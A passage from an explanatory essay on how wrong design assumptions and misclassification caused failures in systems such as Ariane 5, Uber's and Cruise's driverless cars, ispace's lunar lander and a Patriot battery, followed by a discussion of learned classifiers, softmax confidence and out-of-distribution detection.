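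Leyman concluded that the crew, the aircraft and the conditions were all potential causes, and that singling one out was not useful. That seems right, but the logic can still be called a design error because it relied on an assumption about landings that was false for this one. Calling it a design error does not mean the designers were to blame for the whole accident.

### Ariane 5 flight 501

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up on its first flight, on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds after the launch sequence began. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the report of the inquiry chaired by Jacques-Louis Lions, traced the loss to a calculation that served no purpose after liftoff.

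Two identical units measured Ariane 5's orientation and movement, one active and the other running alongside as a backup. Their software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4, including a function that aligned the instruments before launch. On Ariane 4, this function kept running for 50 seconds after the units entered flight mode, so that engineers could restart a briefly interrupted countdown without repeating the alignment, which took 45 minutes or more. Engineers used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the function, but it was kept, presumably because nobody wanted to change software that worked.

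As part of the alignment, the software calculated a value related to the rocket's horizontal speed and converted it into a 16-bit integer, which can hold only whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4 early in its flight, so about 37 seconds into the sequence the value became too large for the format and the conversion produced an error. The function would have switched off about ten seconds later.

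The specification required a unit to report any such error, record the details and shut down its processor. The backup unit did this first. The active unit did the same within the next 72-millisecond cycle, so the main computer had no working unit to switch to. The active unit was sending diagnostic data, which the main computer processed as flight data. The computer then swung the engine nozzles to their limits, and the rocket turned so sharply that aerodynamic forces tore it apart.

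The engineers left the conversion unprotected on purpose, so it was not a coding slip. They had identified seven variables that could cause this kind of error, but protected only four to keep the processor's workload below 80 per cent. They reasoned that the other three were either physically limited or had a large safety margin. Because the software had flown successfully on Ariane 4, they had little reason to doubt this reasoning. The inquiry found no evidence that anyone had checked it against trajectory data.

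The shutdown rule relied on a different false assumption, that an error in one unit meant a random hardware fault. Suppose each unit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking down on a flight. If the breakdowns are independent, both units fail on 1 flight in 1,000,000, and shutting down the faulty one makes sense. But when identical software processes nearly identical data, a software fault affects both units. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a flight produces a value the software cannot handle, both units fail on 1 flight in 1,000, and the backup provides no protection. On flight 501, the hardware of both units was working when they shut down.

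In both cases the code did what the engineers had agreed it should do, but the assumptions were false on Ariane 5. ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) reproduces the conclusion of the board, which blamed "specification and design errors" in the units' software. Running the alignment function after lift-off was arguably a wrong rule, because no requirement of Ariane 5 called for it, but it would only have wasted processor time if the assumption about its values had been true.

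The project partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the requirements for these units. Lions considers this the main reason nobody tested them on it. A ground test with simulated signals would have exposed the fault. In the full simulations of the flight, engineers replaced both units with software models, so the faulty conversion never ran. The European Space Agency responded by having the alignment function switch off after lift-off and by ending the automatic shutdown of the processor. It also promised to test the units on real trajectories.

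### How a situation goes missing

Sometimes designers fail to imagine a situation that the system will meet. Beggs and Tucker (2014), in *Analogue-digital systems with modes of physical behaviour*, describe the design of a driverless racing car. Its programmers might begin with three situations: a clear track, other cars nearby and an impending collision. These may be enough to win a race, but if the car comes to rest undamaged on the grass, the programmers have to add a fourth. A little more thought would have revealed that gap, but probably not the fuel icing suspected in the Heathrow accident of 2008. Rakow (2023), in *Framing Relevance for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, accepts that no model of the world made during design will match reality, and leaves robustness against the unknown to later stages of design.

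In other cases designers imagine the situation but judge it too rare to matter. This can be sensible, but they can easily misjudge rarity by considering one machine at a time. Suppose a delivery robot meets wet concrete on one trip in a million. A single robot that makes 20 trips a day would meet it about once in 137 years, but a fleet of 500 would meet it about every 100 days. Designers also have to weigh the chance against the harm. When the FAA proposed the new shock absorbers for the A320, one commenter asked for 60 months to fit them because the combination of factors that could cause an accident was so unlikely. The FAA agreed that this was unlikely but allowed only 18 months.

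One team may also know about a situation without the information reaching the team that needs it. Ariane 5's planners knew how fast the rocket would travel, but that information was not in the requirements for the measuring units. Something similar may have happened with the A320. By Leyman's estimate, its braking logic worked at up to 23 knots above the normal approach speed. Under Airbus's manual, pilots could add 15 knots in windshear, which left a margin of 8 knots for gusts. Under Lufthansa's, they could add 20, which left 3. The safety of the braking logic's assumption therefore depended partly on the extra speed allowed in the airline's manual.

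Reusing software in a new system can make its assumptions false even if the software itself doesn't change. This kind of error is especially deceptive because the old system's success looks like evidence that the new one will work. Ariane 4's successful flights were evidence that the alignment software suited that rocket, but the engineers had no comparable evidence for Ariane 5.

The world can also change around a system that stays where it is. *Miscomputation in software* (Petricek, 2017) gives the example of old programs that stored only the last two digits of the year. They worked until the end of 1999, after which "00" could mean 2000 or 1900. A character in the paper's imagined classroom says this happened because nobody expected the programs to be running in 2000. The programmers' false assumption was about how long people would keep using their software.

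### Unforeseen, or foreseen and left out

The designers did not foresee the wet concrete. The oversized value on Ariane 5 was closer to being foreseen and dismissed, because engineers had considered whether that variable could cause an error and decided it would not. The loss of Hitomi is also a borderline case, because reviewers had discussed part of the problem. The machine behaves the same way whether its designers missed a situation or dismissed it, but the difference matters to the people who have to fix it and to courts that ask what a manufacturer could have foreseen.

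Leaving out a known situation is often reasonable. Easterbrook points out that designers can simplify a system by assuming something they know is sometimes false, provided they restrict where people use the system. Makers of driverless cars call the stated conditions of use an *operational design domain*, which covers things like roads, weather and speeds. If the delivery robot's designers know about wet concrete, they can keep the simple test for a clear path and instruct whoever plans the routes to avoid any that pass building sites.

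This works only if the assumption reaches that person, and on Ariane 5 it did not. Lions found no justification in the source code for leaving three variables unprotected, and the mass of project documents effectively hid the decision from outside reviewers. The specification for the measuring units also omitted the operating limits that followed from how the engineers had built them. If it had stated the largest horizontal value the software could handle, somebody could have compared it with the planned trajectory before the launch.

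An unforeseen situation leaves no such record to pass on. Designers can still write down the assumptions they notice, and a reader with different experience may see that one is false. For example, a roadworker would probably object at once to the assumption that "every grey, level surface can carry a loaded robot". Safety standards for unknown situations also call for designers to search for what they have missed.

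### How often the requirements are at fault

Two older studies suggest that requirements cause a large share of serious software problems. In *Analyzing Software Requirements Errors in Safety-Critical, Embedded Systems* (1993), Robyn Lutz examined 387 software errors in the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. Engineers had found them during integration and system testing, when they ran the parts of the software together. Lutz traced the errors to the human mistakes and weaknesses in the development process behind them. Few were coding mistakes within a single module. The errors that could endanger a spacecraft came mostly from differences between the written requirements and what the system needed to work, and from misunderstandings about how the software interacted with the rest of the spacecraft.

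Lutz's figures cover only the errors that survived until the later tests. Programmers normally test each module before it is combined with the others, and those tests would already have removed many coding slips. The surviving errors may be the more worrying ones, but the figures do not give the proportion of each type among all the errors the programmers made.

The UK Health and Safety Executive looked at accidents and other incidents instead. In *Out of Control*, first published in 1995, it analysed 34 incidents involving industrial control systems and assigned each to the stage at which its primary cause arose:

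| Stage | Share of 34 incidents |
|---|---|
| Specification | 44% |
| Changes after commissioning | 21% |
| Design and implementation | 15% |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% |

The row for "design and implementation" covers mistakes in building a system after it has been specified, so it is closer to coding slips than to design errors as defined here. Most design errors would fall under specification, which would also include wrong rules. Some would fall under changes after commissioning, when a modification or a new use makes an old assumption false. Each of the 34 incidents accounts for about 3 percentage points, so the exact shares mean little, but the lead of specification over design and implementation, 15 incidents to 5, is harder to dismiss.

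Neither study separates cases where W is false from cases where a rule fails even though W is true, so neither gives a rate for design errors alone. Both predate driverless taxis and AI agents by decades. They are good evidence that correct code was often not enough in the spacecraft and factories of their time, but their percentages should not be applied to systems that learn their behaviour from data.

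## Misclassification: how an unfamiliar situation is taken for a familiar one

The A320's braking logic could classify the aircraft only as in flight or on the ground. At Warsaw, it classified an aircraft that was rolling along the runway as in flight. Many design errors involve this kind of misclassification.

### How a closed list works

A situation list is *closed* if the program must give every input one of the labels on it, with no option for "none of these". The program compares the sensor data, *x*, with each label, chooses the best match, *f*(*x*), and carries out the response for that label, *r*(*f*(*x*)). The response depends only on the label, so two situations with the same label get the same response, however different they are.

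The delivery robot's table is not closed, because an input such as steam can fail all four tests. Suppose the designers close it by making the program score how well the view fits each row, from 0 to 100, and choose the row with the highest score. A child crouches on the pavement to tie a shoelace and keeps still. "Clear path" scores 5, "pedestrian ahead" 30 (the shape is neither upright nor moving), "red crossing light" 0 and "fixed obstacle" 85. The robot therefore treats the child as a fixed obstacle and steers round without slowing. It passes 10 centimetres away, which would be safe if the obstacle were a bin, but the child stands up and steps into its side.

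Closing the list also changes what the robot does in steam. The four scores might be 8, 3, 1 and 4, all very low, but 8 is still the highest, so the robot classifies the steam as a clear path and drives on.

Designers often add a label such as "other" for anything that fits no other label. This helps only if the system responds cautiously to things with that label. Designers have to choose a response to "other" just as they do for "pedestrian", and that choice rests on an assumption about how unknown things behave.

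As with the wet concrete, a wrong match is usually more dangerous than no match, because it triggers no alarm or fallback, such as stopping, and anyone watching remotely sees a normal label. The wrong label also affects later planning. Once the program has classified a shape as a bin, it plans as if the shape will stay where it is. The designers could catch the error with the steam by requiring a score of at least 50, but the child's score of 85 would still pass. Neural networks can also give high confidence scores to wrong matches.

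### A pedestrian in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a woman pushed a bicycle across a dry, lit road in Tempe, Arizona, where there was no crosswalk. A Volvo carrying Uber's experimental driving system approached at about 44 mph. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The car hit the woman at 39 mph and killed her.

According to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board, radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 350 feet away. The software could label what it detected only as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or other, and it never labelled her a pedestrian.

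| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
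| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a factual report from the same investigation, explains how the program used an object's label to predict its movement. Most labels came with a goal, such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane. The program combined this goal with the object's earlier positions (its tracking history). An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the program treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it lay directly in the car's path.

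Whenever the label changed, the program stopped using the object's tracking history. For example, an object might be at the kerb, 0.7 metres into the road half a second later, and 1.4 metres into the road after another half second. From these positions, a program can calculate that the object is crossing at 1.4 metres a second and when it will reach the car's lane. Without the first two positions, the program has only an object 1.4 metres from the kerb and cannot calculate whether it is moving.

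The system therefore made one of two wrong predictions about the woman, neither of which had her crossing the road. Just after changing her label, it treated her as stationary, and when a label lasted, it treated her as a vehicle or bicycle following its lane.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the program planned to steer to the right of what it had classified as a stationary object. At 1.2 seconds, it reclassified the object as a bicycle in the car's own lane, and that plan no longer worked. The system now classified the situation as an emergency, meaning that avoiding a collision would take harder or more sudden braking than its limits allowed. It held back the brakes for one second to check the hazard and give the operator time to intervene, but did not alert the operator when this second began. When the second ended, the collision was unavoidable within the braking limits. In that case the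 design called for an alarm and a gradual slowdown, even though hard braking would have reduced the force of the impact.

The changing labels had already used up most of the available time when the one-second delay began. The system could increase its braking by only 5 metres per second squared each second, so it needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum of 7 metres per second squared, but only 1.2 seconds remained before impact. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that even without the delay, braking within those limits would have cut the impact speed only to about 35 mph. The NTSB found that an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking fully as late as about two seconds before impact.

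The designers had assumed that pedestrians cross at crossings. The system assigned no goal to a pedestrian anywhere else, and could predict a crossing there only from the object's movement, and only while it kept classifying the object as a pedestrian. The report gives two slightly different explanations for the system's failure to classify the pedestrian correctly. One passage links the failure to the absence of a crosswalk, while according to another, the system could identify pedestrians but had no provision for their crossing elsewhere. Under either explanation, a correct classification would have helped only if the system had kept it.

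Uber knew that people cross roads away from crossings. Its operators reported occasionally encountering them, and were trained for it. The fleet had also driven this route about 50,000 times, which may have made the omission look harmless.

The design also relied on the operator to watch the road. The operator was streaming a video on a phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The board named this distraction the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking to avoid possible interference between radars. When Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, re-enacted the crash with a standard Volvo and a dummy pushing a bicycle, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

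Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed, to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and to brake without the delay. In Uber's simulation of the accident, the new version classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. The simulation is good evidence that the changes dealt with this situation, but weaker evidence that they would work in situations Uber had not yet encountered.

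### A collision in San Francisco

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan struck a woman crossing a San Francisco street against the signal. The impact threw her into the next lane, where a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary, hit her at 18.6 mph. Its left front wheel ran over her, and the car stopped with her underneath. The engineering firm Exponent analysed the accident for Cruise, which filed the analysis with California's utilities regulator (Cruise, 2024).

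The software could no longer track the woman steadily after the Nissan hit her, but it detected that something was ahead and began to brake. It handled unknown objects more cautiously than Uber's software had. When responding to a collision, it treated everything other than a motor vehicle or similarly large object as a vulnerable person. Its response after the impact depended on which side of the car she had hit.

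The software could label a collision as front, rear, left or right, but had no label for a person under the car. It chose the label based on where it had tracked the object just before the impact. The woman was so close to the car that its lidar, which measures distances with laser light, detected only her raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and classified a frontal collision as a side impact.

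A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop, but the software responded to this side impact by trying to pull over in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but its map had the lane's edge wrong, so the software did not classify the position as a stopping place. The car stood still for less than a tenth of a second, then drove about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph, dragging the woman with it.

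A second misclassification stopped the car. The woman's body resisted the car's movement, one wheel's rotation drifted out of step with the others, and the software wrongly classified this as a vehicle malfunction. Stopping happened to be the right response. The car might otherwise have gone on for up to 100 feet, according to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024).

The designers assumed that an object's last tracked position shows where it is when the car hits it. This is reasonable for somebody standing in front of the car, but it failed for somebody lying close to the bumper. NHTSA quotes Cruise as saying that the defect, which affected 950 vehicles, could arise after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path. The designers also assumed that a car is safer out of traffic after a less severe collision. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault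 that could have contributed, so the published evidence points to a gap in the design.

About 4.8 seconds before the car hit the woman, its predicted paths for her and the Nissan were already consistent with a collision between them. The planning software compared each path with the car's own route but did not check whether the two might collide, so it could not plan for a collision between other road users.

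Exponent concluded that the intermittent labelling of the woman did not contribute to the car's response after the impact, because the software would have treated any small object the same way. Koopman sees a wider problem in the software losing track of a pedestrian a few feet away, after the car had tracked her for more than half a minute and its camera had recorded the Nissan hitting her. Koopman argues that, given this history, the car should have stayed still until a remote operator had assessed the scene. Operators connected within about five seconds, but the car was already pulling over.

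These conclusions are compatible because Exponent explained how the existing design produced the movement, and Koopman considered which evidence a better design would have used. Koopman also advises readers to assume that the commissioned reports present Cruise as favourably as possible. That caution matters most for Exponent's judgement that the first impact may have been unavoidable, and least for its account of the wrong label, which does not favour Cruise.

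### A crater rim on the Moon

In April 2023, the first lunar lander built by the Japanese company ispace crossed the rim of Atlas crater on its way to a landing site inside. The ground beyond the rim was about 3 kilometres lower, so the lander's height above it suddenly increased. According to Mehta's *Moon Monday #129*, the laser rangefinder measured the change correctly.

The onboard software classified the correct reading as a sensor fault. According to ispace (2023), the software compared the measured altitude with its own estimate and rejected any measurement that differed too much. After the measured altitude jumped at the rim, it blocked the rangefinder's data and relied on its estimate alone.

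The lander then carried out most of its landing sequence correctly, but at the wrong altitude. It slowed to less than 1 metre a second while upright, with an estimated altitude of zero and a true altitude of about 5 kilometres. At 1 metre a second, it would have needed another 83 minutes to reach the surface. It ran out of fuel on the way down and, the company believes, fell.

Ryo Ujiie, ispace's chief technology officer, told reporters that the filter was meant to make the control system more robust against a failed sensor, according to SpaceNews. A lander that relied on a broken rangefinder could also crash. But the filter was reliable only if correct readings never differed from the estimate by as much as faulty ones, and that depends on the terrain.

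ispace changed the landing site after completing the design review in February 2021. It decided Atlas would be a more interesting destination, according to Deccan Herald's *Software glitch led to Japanese moon lander crash, finds investigation*. The company ran many landing simulations, but they did not adequately represent the ground along the new route. The error resembles the reuse of Ariane 4's software on Ariane 5.

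### A Tornado over Kuwait

The fourth case involves a weapon operated by people. On 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, an American Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) presents the British inquiry's findings.

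The Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters. The symbol on the display indicated that such a missile was flying directly at the battery. The crew sent the aircraft an electronic "identification friend or foe" (IFF) request, received no reply, and fired in self-defence.

The Patriot was not fully autonomous, because the crew decided to fire. The classification was automatic, however, and the crew had little chance to correct it. They had about a minute to decide, and their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. That training had focused on recognising generic threats, with little on false alarms.

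The criteria for classifying a target as an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and a Tornado beginning its descent met them. One criterion was the lack of an IFF reply, which is reliable only if friendly aircraft reply. This Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, probably in its power supply, and the cockpit gave no warning. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler IFF mode that all the coalition's aircraft used, and some of its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

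Broad criteria are dangerous in busy airspace, as a hypothetical calculation shows. Suppose that 1 friendly aircraft in 100 fails to answer, and that 1 in 20 of those flies like a missile. Then 1 friendly flight in 2,000 meets the criteria. If the battery tracks 2,000 friendly flights and the enemy fires one missile, a match is as likely to be a friendly aircraft as a missile. If the enemy fires none, every match is a friendly aircraft. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been tighter and based on the known Iraqi threat. Tighter criteria could, however, miss an unfamiliar missile.

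*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failure of the aircraft's IFF and found that the battery's crew had followed existing procedures. But Caplin (2004), speaking for the British government in Parliament, said that no single cause was to blame and listed the "wide classification criteria" among several factors. The inquiry agreed that a working IFF reply would have prevented the engagement. But neither a missile nor an aircraft with a broken transmitter replies, so the breadth of the other criteria also mattered.

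### Evidence against the label

In all four cases, evidence that could have corrected the label was available or about to arrive. The woman's successive positions in Tempe showed that she was crossing the road, but the program discarded them. A side camera on the Cruise car had the trapped woman's legs in view until the car finally stopped, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify them. The lunar lander's rangefinder gave the right altitude, but the filter blocked the reading. The Ministry of Defence concluded that if the missile crew in Kuwait had delayed firing, the Tornado would probably have received a different label as its flight path changed.

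Whether a system should wait for more evidence depends on what the machine does in the meantime. A stationary car can usually stay where it is with little harm, but a car travelling at 43 mph covers about 19 metres every second. Uber's software waited for one second while the car kept moving towards the woman. Cruise's software began a new manoeuvre almost at once, when it should have waited.

The responses were also reasonable for the labels that triggered them. A bicycle in the next lane usually stays in its lane, and a lander should ignore a broken rangefinder. Uber's emergency response is the exception. The system did not brake hard when a collision was unavoidable, which was questionable even with the right label.

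### Filters and fault detectors

Engineers add filters and fault detectors to protect a system from bad data, but these components are also classifiers. ispace's filter labelled each measurement "good" or "faulty" by comparing it with the estimate, and had no label for a correct measurement that showed the estimate was wrong.

Such a filter can also prolong its own error. Let *e* be the estimated altitude, *m* the measured altitude and *T* the largest difference the filter accepts. If |*m* − *e*| ≤ *T*, the software uses *m* to correct *e*. Otherwise it ignores *m* and updates *e* from its calculation of the lander's movement.

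Suppose the filter rejects any measured altitude that differs from its estimate by more than 1 kilometre, and the estimate is 7 kilometres when the lander crosses a rim 3 kilometres high. The measurement jumps to 10 kilometres, and the filter rejects it. After the lander descends another kilometre, the estimate is 6 and the measurement is 9, so the difference is still 3 and the filter rejects the new measurement too. The estimate can no longer recover, because only an accepted measurement could correct it. If the ground had fallen by the same 3 kilometres along a gentle slope, each measurement would have differed only slightly from the last estimate, and the filter would have accepted them all.

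The software on Hitomi, a Japanese satellite, rejected correct star-tracker readings because they differed from its false estimate of the satellite's orientation. The difference grew because the software kept calculating a rotation that did not exist. In a related error, Ariane 5's measuring units treated a number too large for its format as a hardware failure and shut down working processors.

If a healthy sensor gives a wild reading once in 1,000 measurements, and each is independent of the last, the chance of ten in a row is 1 in 10³⁰, so ten rejections in a row practically rule out random noise. But the system cannot tell from the rejections alone whether the sensor has broken or the estimate is wrong, because a rangefinder stuck 3 kilometres too high would produce the same run as a wrong estimate.

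To tell these apart, the software needs information that depends on neither the sensor nor the estimate, such as a reading from a different kind of instrument. A terrain map showing that the route crosses a 3-kilometre cliff could also help, if the lander's calculated position is accurate enough to use it. Hitomi's Sun check did not use independent information of this kind.

Raising the threshold is simpler, but it weakens the protection. With *T* at 4 kilometres, the filter in the example would have accepted the correct reading at the rim. It would also have accepted a reading 3.9 kilometres too high from a broken rangefinder, and a lander that relied on that reading could hit the ground before it began its final braking.

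## Learned systems: when nobody wrote the list or the responses

ispace's engineers chose the threshold at which the lander's filter rejected a measurement, so an investigator could find that number and ask whether it was sensible. A system that learns its behaviour from data may contain no such number. Its designers choose the examples and a measure of success, and a training program does the rest.

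Suppose the makers of the delivery robot replace its table with a neural network, a program whose output depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. They take 100,000 photographs of pavements and pay people to label each one "clear path", "pedestrian" and so on. The training program gives the network a photograph, compares the output with the label, and adjusts the numbers slightly to bring the output closer to the label. After many rounds, the network labels most of the photographs correctly, and usually similar new ones too. The situations that the photographs happen to show have now replaced the situation list.

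In *reinforcement learning*, the network learns from rewards instead of labels. It might drive a simulated robot, gaining 10 points for a delivery and losing 100 for a collision. Training makes the actions that led to high totals more likely. The designers specify the outcomes they want, and training finds the responses.

### Where the two errors enter

Both errors have counterparts in training:

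| Error | Robot with a written table | Trained robot |
|---|---|---|
| Coding slip | Somebody types 0.2 metres instead of 2 | The training script reads the label file one line out, so each photograph gets its neighbour's label |
| Wrong rule | The specification gives 0.2 metres | The labelling guide tells annotators to mark seated people as fixed obstacles |
| Design error | No row covers wet concrete | No photograph shows wet concrete |

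A reward can also contain a slip, such as a missing minus sign that makes a collision earn 100 points, or a wrong rule, such as a decision to penalise only collisions that damage the robot. As with the written table, checking the existing photographs will not reveal that one of concrete is missing.

Training data corresponds imperfectly to a written table, partly because a table either has a row for a situation or does not. If 3 of the 100,000 photographs show a crouching child, the situation is in the data, but perhaps too rarely to have much effect on the network. Nobody can say exactly how many photographs would be equivalent to a row in the table.

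The effects of a wrong label are also harder to predict than those of a wrong row. One wrong label among thousands of correct ones may change nothing, but a few hundred that are wrong in the same way can cause the network to treat seated people as obstacles, even in poses that no annotator saw. Because the network learns how to recognise things from the labels, a programming error in them shows up as a misclassification.

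A gap in the list of classes can cause wrong labels. ImageNet-1k, a standard collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, has wrong labels on an estimated 6 per cent of the 50,000 validation images that researchers use to test classifiers. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) examined 2,597 validation images that an earlier review could not assign to any class, and confirmed that 655 showed something outside all 1,000 classes. The original label for a cloudy sky was "wool", and the label for a hexagonal pattern was "honeycomb". The annotators had a closed list, and when the same kind of mislabelling occurs in training data, the network learns the wrong label as if it were correct.

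### Failures on familiar questions

Some failures of learned systems fit neither category. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 language models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The best five models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, and got at least one answer right in every family. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants, their average fell to 85.8 per cent.

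If a model answers a question correctly one day and wrongly the next, its training produced the right response but did not make it reliable. It would be odd to call the situation missing from the training, since the model has already handled it correctly, and there may be no wrong label or reward behind the error.

Small error rates add up when an autonomous system takes many steps. If a system gets each step right 97 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it completes four steps without a mistake 89 per cent of the time and 100 steps only about 5 per cent of the time. These figures are only a rough guide, because real errors are not fully independent and a system may notice and correct some of them.

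Most of the remaining mistakes happened at the recognition step. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers Kelly and colleagues recorded, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with these errors than with text. The exact share depends on the choice of questions, since each family of questions began with one that at least one model had already got wrong. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), which used only visual tasks, attributed 53 per cent of 8,573 failures to perception, 41 per cent to inferring things the picture did not show, and 5 per cent to faulty reasoning.

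### What a confidence figure measures

A network that classifies images usually reports a percentage along with its label. It first computes a score for each class, which can be any number, positive or negative. A formula called *softmax* then turns the scores into percentages. If the scores are *z*₁, *z*₂ and so on, the share for class *i* is

*p*ᵢ = e^*z*ᵢ / (e^*z*₁ + e^*z*₂ + … + e^*z*ₙ)

where e is about 2.718. Raising e to each score makes every value positive, and dividing by the total makes the shares add up to 100 per cent.

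Suppose the robot's network has three classes, and its scores for the object ahead are 2 for "pedestrian", 5 for "bin" and 1 for "lamp post". The exponentials are 7.4, 148.4 and 2.7, which add up to 158.5. The rounded shares are 5, 94 and 2 per cent, so the network reports a bin with 94 per cent confidence.

The object is a large dog, sitting still. It belongs to none of the three classes, but softmax always divides 100 per cent among them. The 94 per cent means that the network scored the dog as much more like a bin than like a pedestrian or a lamp post. It doesn't measure how closely the dog resembles a bin.

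Softmax depends only on the differences between the scores, so subtracting the same amount from every score leaves the shares unchanged. If each score were 4 lower, at −2, 1 and −3, the object would fit every class less well, but each exponential would shrink by the same factor and the shares would still be 5, 94 and 2 per cent.

Training does not correct this. It rewards the network for telling the listed classes apart, so the network learns whichever features do that. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier for cats and dogs that is shown an aeroplane. If the aeroplane has a feature that separates cats from dogs, the classifier may confidently label it a cat or a dog, although it looks nothing like either.

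### Three ways to detect an unfamiliar input

An *out-of-distribution* input is unlike the data a system was trained on. A detector scores each input for familiarity and flags those that fall below a threshold. The most common detectors require no extra training and use only what the network already computes.

The simplest detector uses the largest softmax share, known as the *maximum softmax probability*. For the dog this is 94 per cent, so the detector would classify it as familiar under any ordinary threshold. The method relies on networks being less confident about unfamiliar things, which is often true but not guaranteed.

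The *energy score* restores the level that softmax discards. In its usual form,

*E* = −ln(e^*z*₁ + e^*z*₂ + … + e^*z*ₙ)

and a lower energy means a more familiar input. The dog's scores of 2, 5 and 1 give an energy of −5.07, while −2, 1 and −3 give −1.07. A threshold between the two would flag only the second input, although both have the same softmax shares.

A third approach measures *distance in feature space*. Before it computes any class scores, the network turns the image into a long list of numbers called features. The detector works out the average features of each class in the training data, then measures how far the new input lies from the nearest average. The usual measure is the squared Mahalanobis distance:

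*d* = min over classes *c* of (*φ* − *μ*c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*φ* − *μ*c)

Here *φ* is the new input's features, *μ*c is the average for class *c*, and Σ records how much the features normally vary. Because the formula divides by this variation, an object closer to the average can still be more unusual for its class. Suppose bins have a variance of 9 in one feature and 1 in another. An object 6 units from the average in the first feature has a distance of 36/9 = 4, but an object only 3 units away in the second has a distance of 9/1 = 9.

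### How well the detectors work

Researchers use two measures to compare detectors. *AUROC* is the chance that a randomly chosen familiar input gets a higher familiarity score than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 100 per cent, and random guessing gives 50 per cent. *FPR@95* is closer to what an engineer needs to know. It is the percentage of unfamiliar inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95 per cent of familiar ones, so a lower figure is better.

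*Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports these averages over five standard collections of unfamiliar images:

| Detector | AUROC | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 81.6% | 57.1% |
| Energy score | 84.0% | 50.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 66.7% | 71.9% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 82.6% | 50.6% |

The relative version subtracts the input's distance from the training data as a whole, which reduces the effect of features that have little to do with any particular class. Even the energy score, the best of these four, accepted about half the unfamiliar images. Newer methods in the same comparison did better, but ReAct, one of the strongest, still accepted 42 per cent.

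The averages hide large differences between collections. The ordinary Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 89.8 per cent on pictures of textures but 48.5 per cent, slightly worse than chance, on a collection designed to be hard. Rozumnyi and colleagues found an even wider range when they tried 21 detectors with the same network. The best detector for each collection accepted 1.2 per cent of one set of plant photographs, but 65 per cent of the 655 images that annotators had forced into ImageNet's classes. These images are close to the listed classes, as a diesel locomotive is to an electric one. The margin of error for 655 images is about 4 percentage points, too small to explain the gap.

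A detector that works well on one kind of unfamiliar image can do worse than chance on another. In *SABRE* (2026), the energy score's AUROC fell from 98.5 per cent when the unfamiliar images were nature photographs to 43.6 per cent when they were medical images of tissue, and the maximum softmax probability's fell from 87.9 to 29.9. An AUROC below 50 per cent means that, more often than not, the detector rates an unfamiliar input as more familiar than a known one. The Mahalanobis distance, last in the table above, was among the detectors that still performed well on tissue. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) also found that the best detector varies with the type of image and the network, because each detector preserves different evidence. An engineer therefore cannot assume that the best detector in a published comparison will work on pavements.

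### Why detection is hard in principle

A detector learns from familiar inputs but must also decide about unfamiliar ones. Two cities might have identical training photographs but different new objects on their pavements. In the first, a new kind of parcel locker looks just like a dented bin, while in the second, the new objects look nothing like bins. Training on the photographs alone would produce the same detector for both cities, but the best detector would flag dented bins in the first and accept them in the second.

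*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) proves that no learning method can succeed at this task under certain general conditions. It also shows that some of those conditions may not hold in practice, and identifies cases where learning is possible. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that several of the negative results become positive under a looser standard of success. Roughly, the strict standard requires one amount of training data to be enough for every case the theory allows, while the looser one lets the amount vary from case to case. The looser standard is less helpful to an engineer who cannot tell which case the robot will meet, and so cannot tell how much data is enough.

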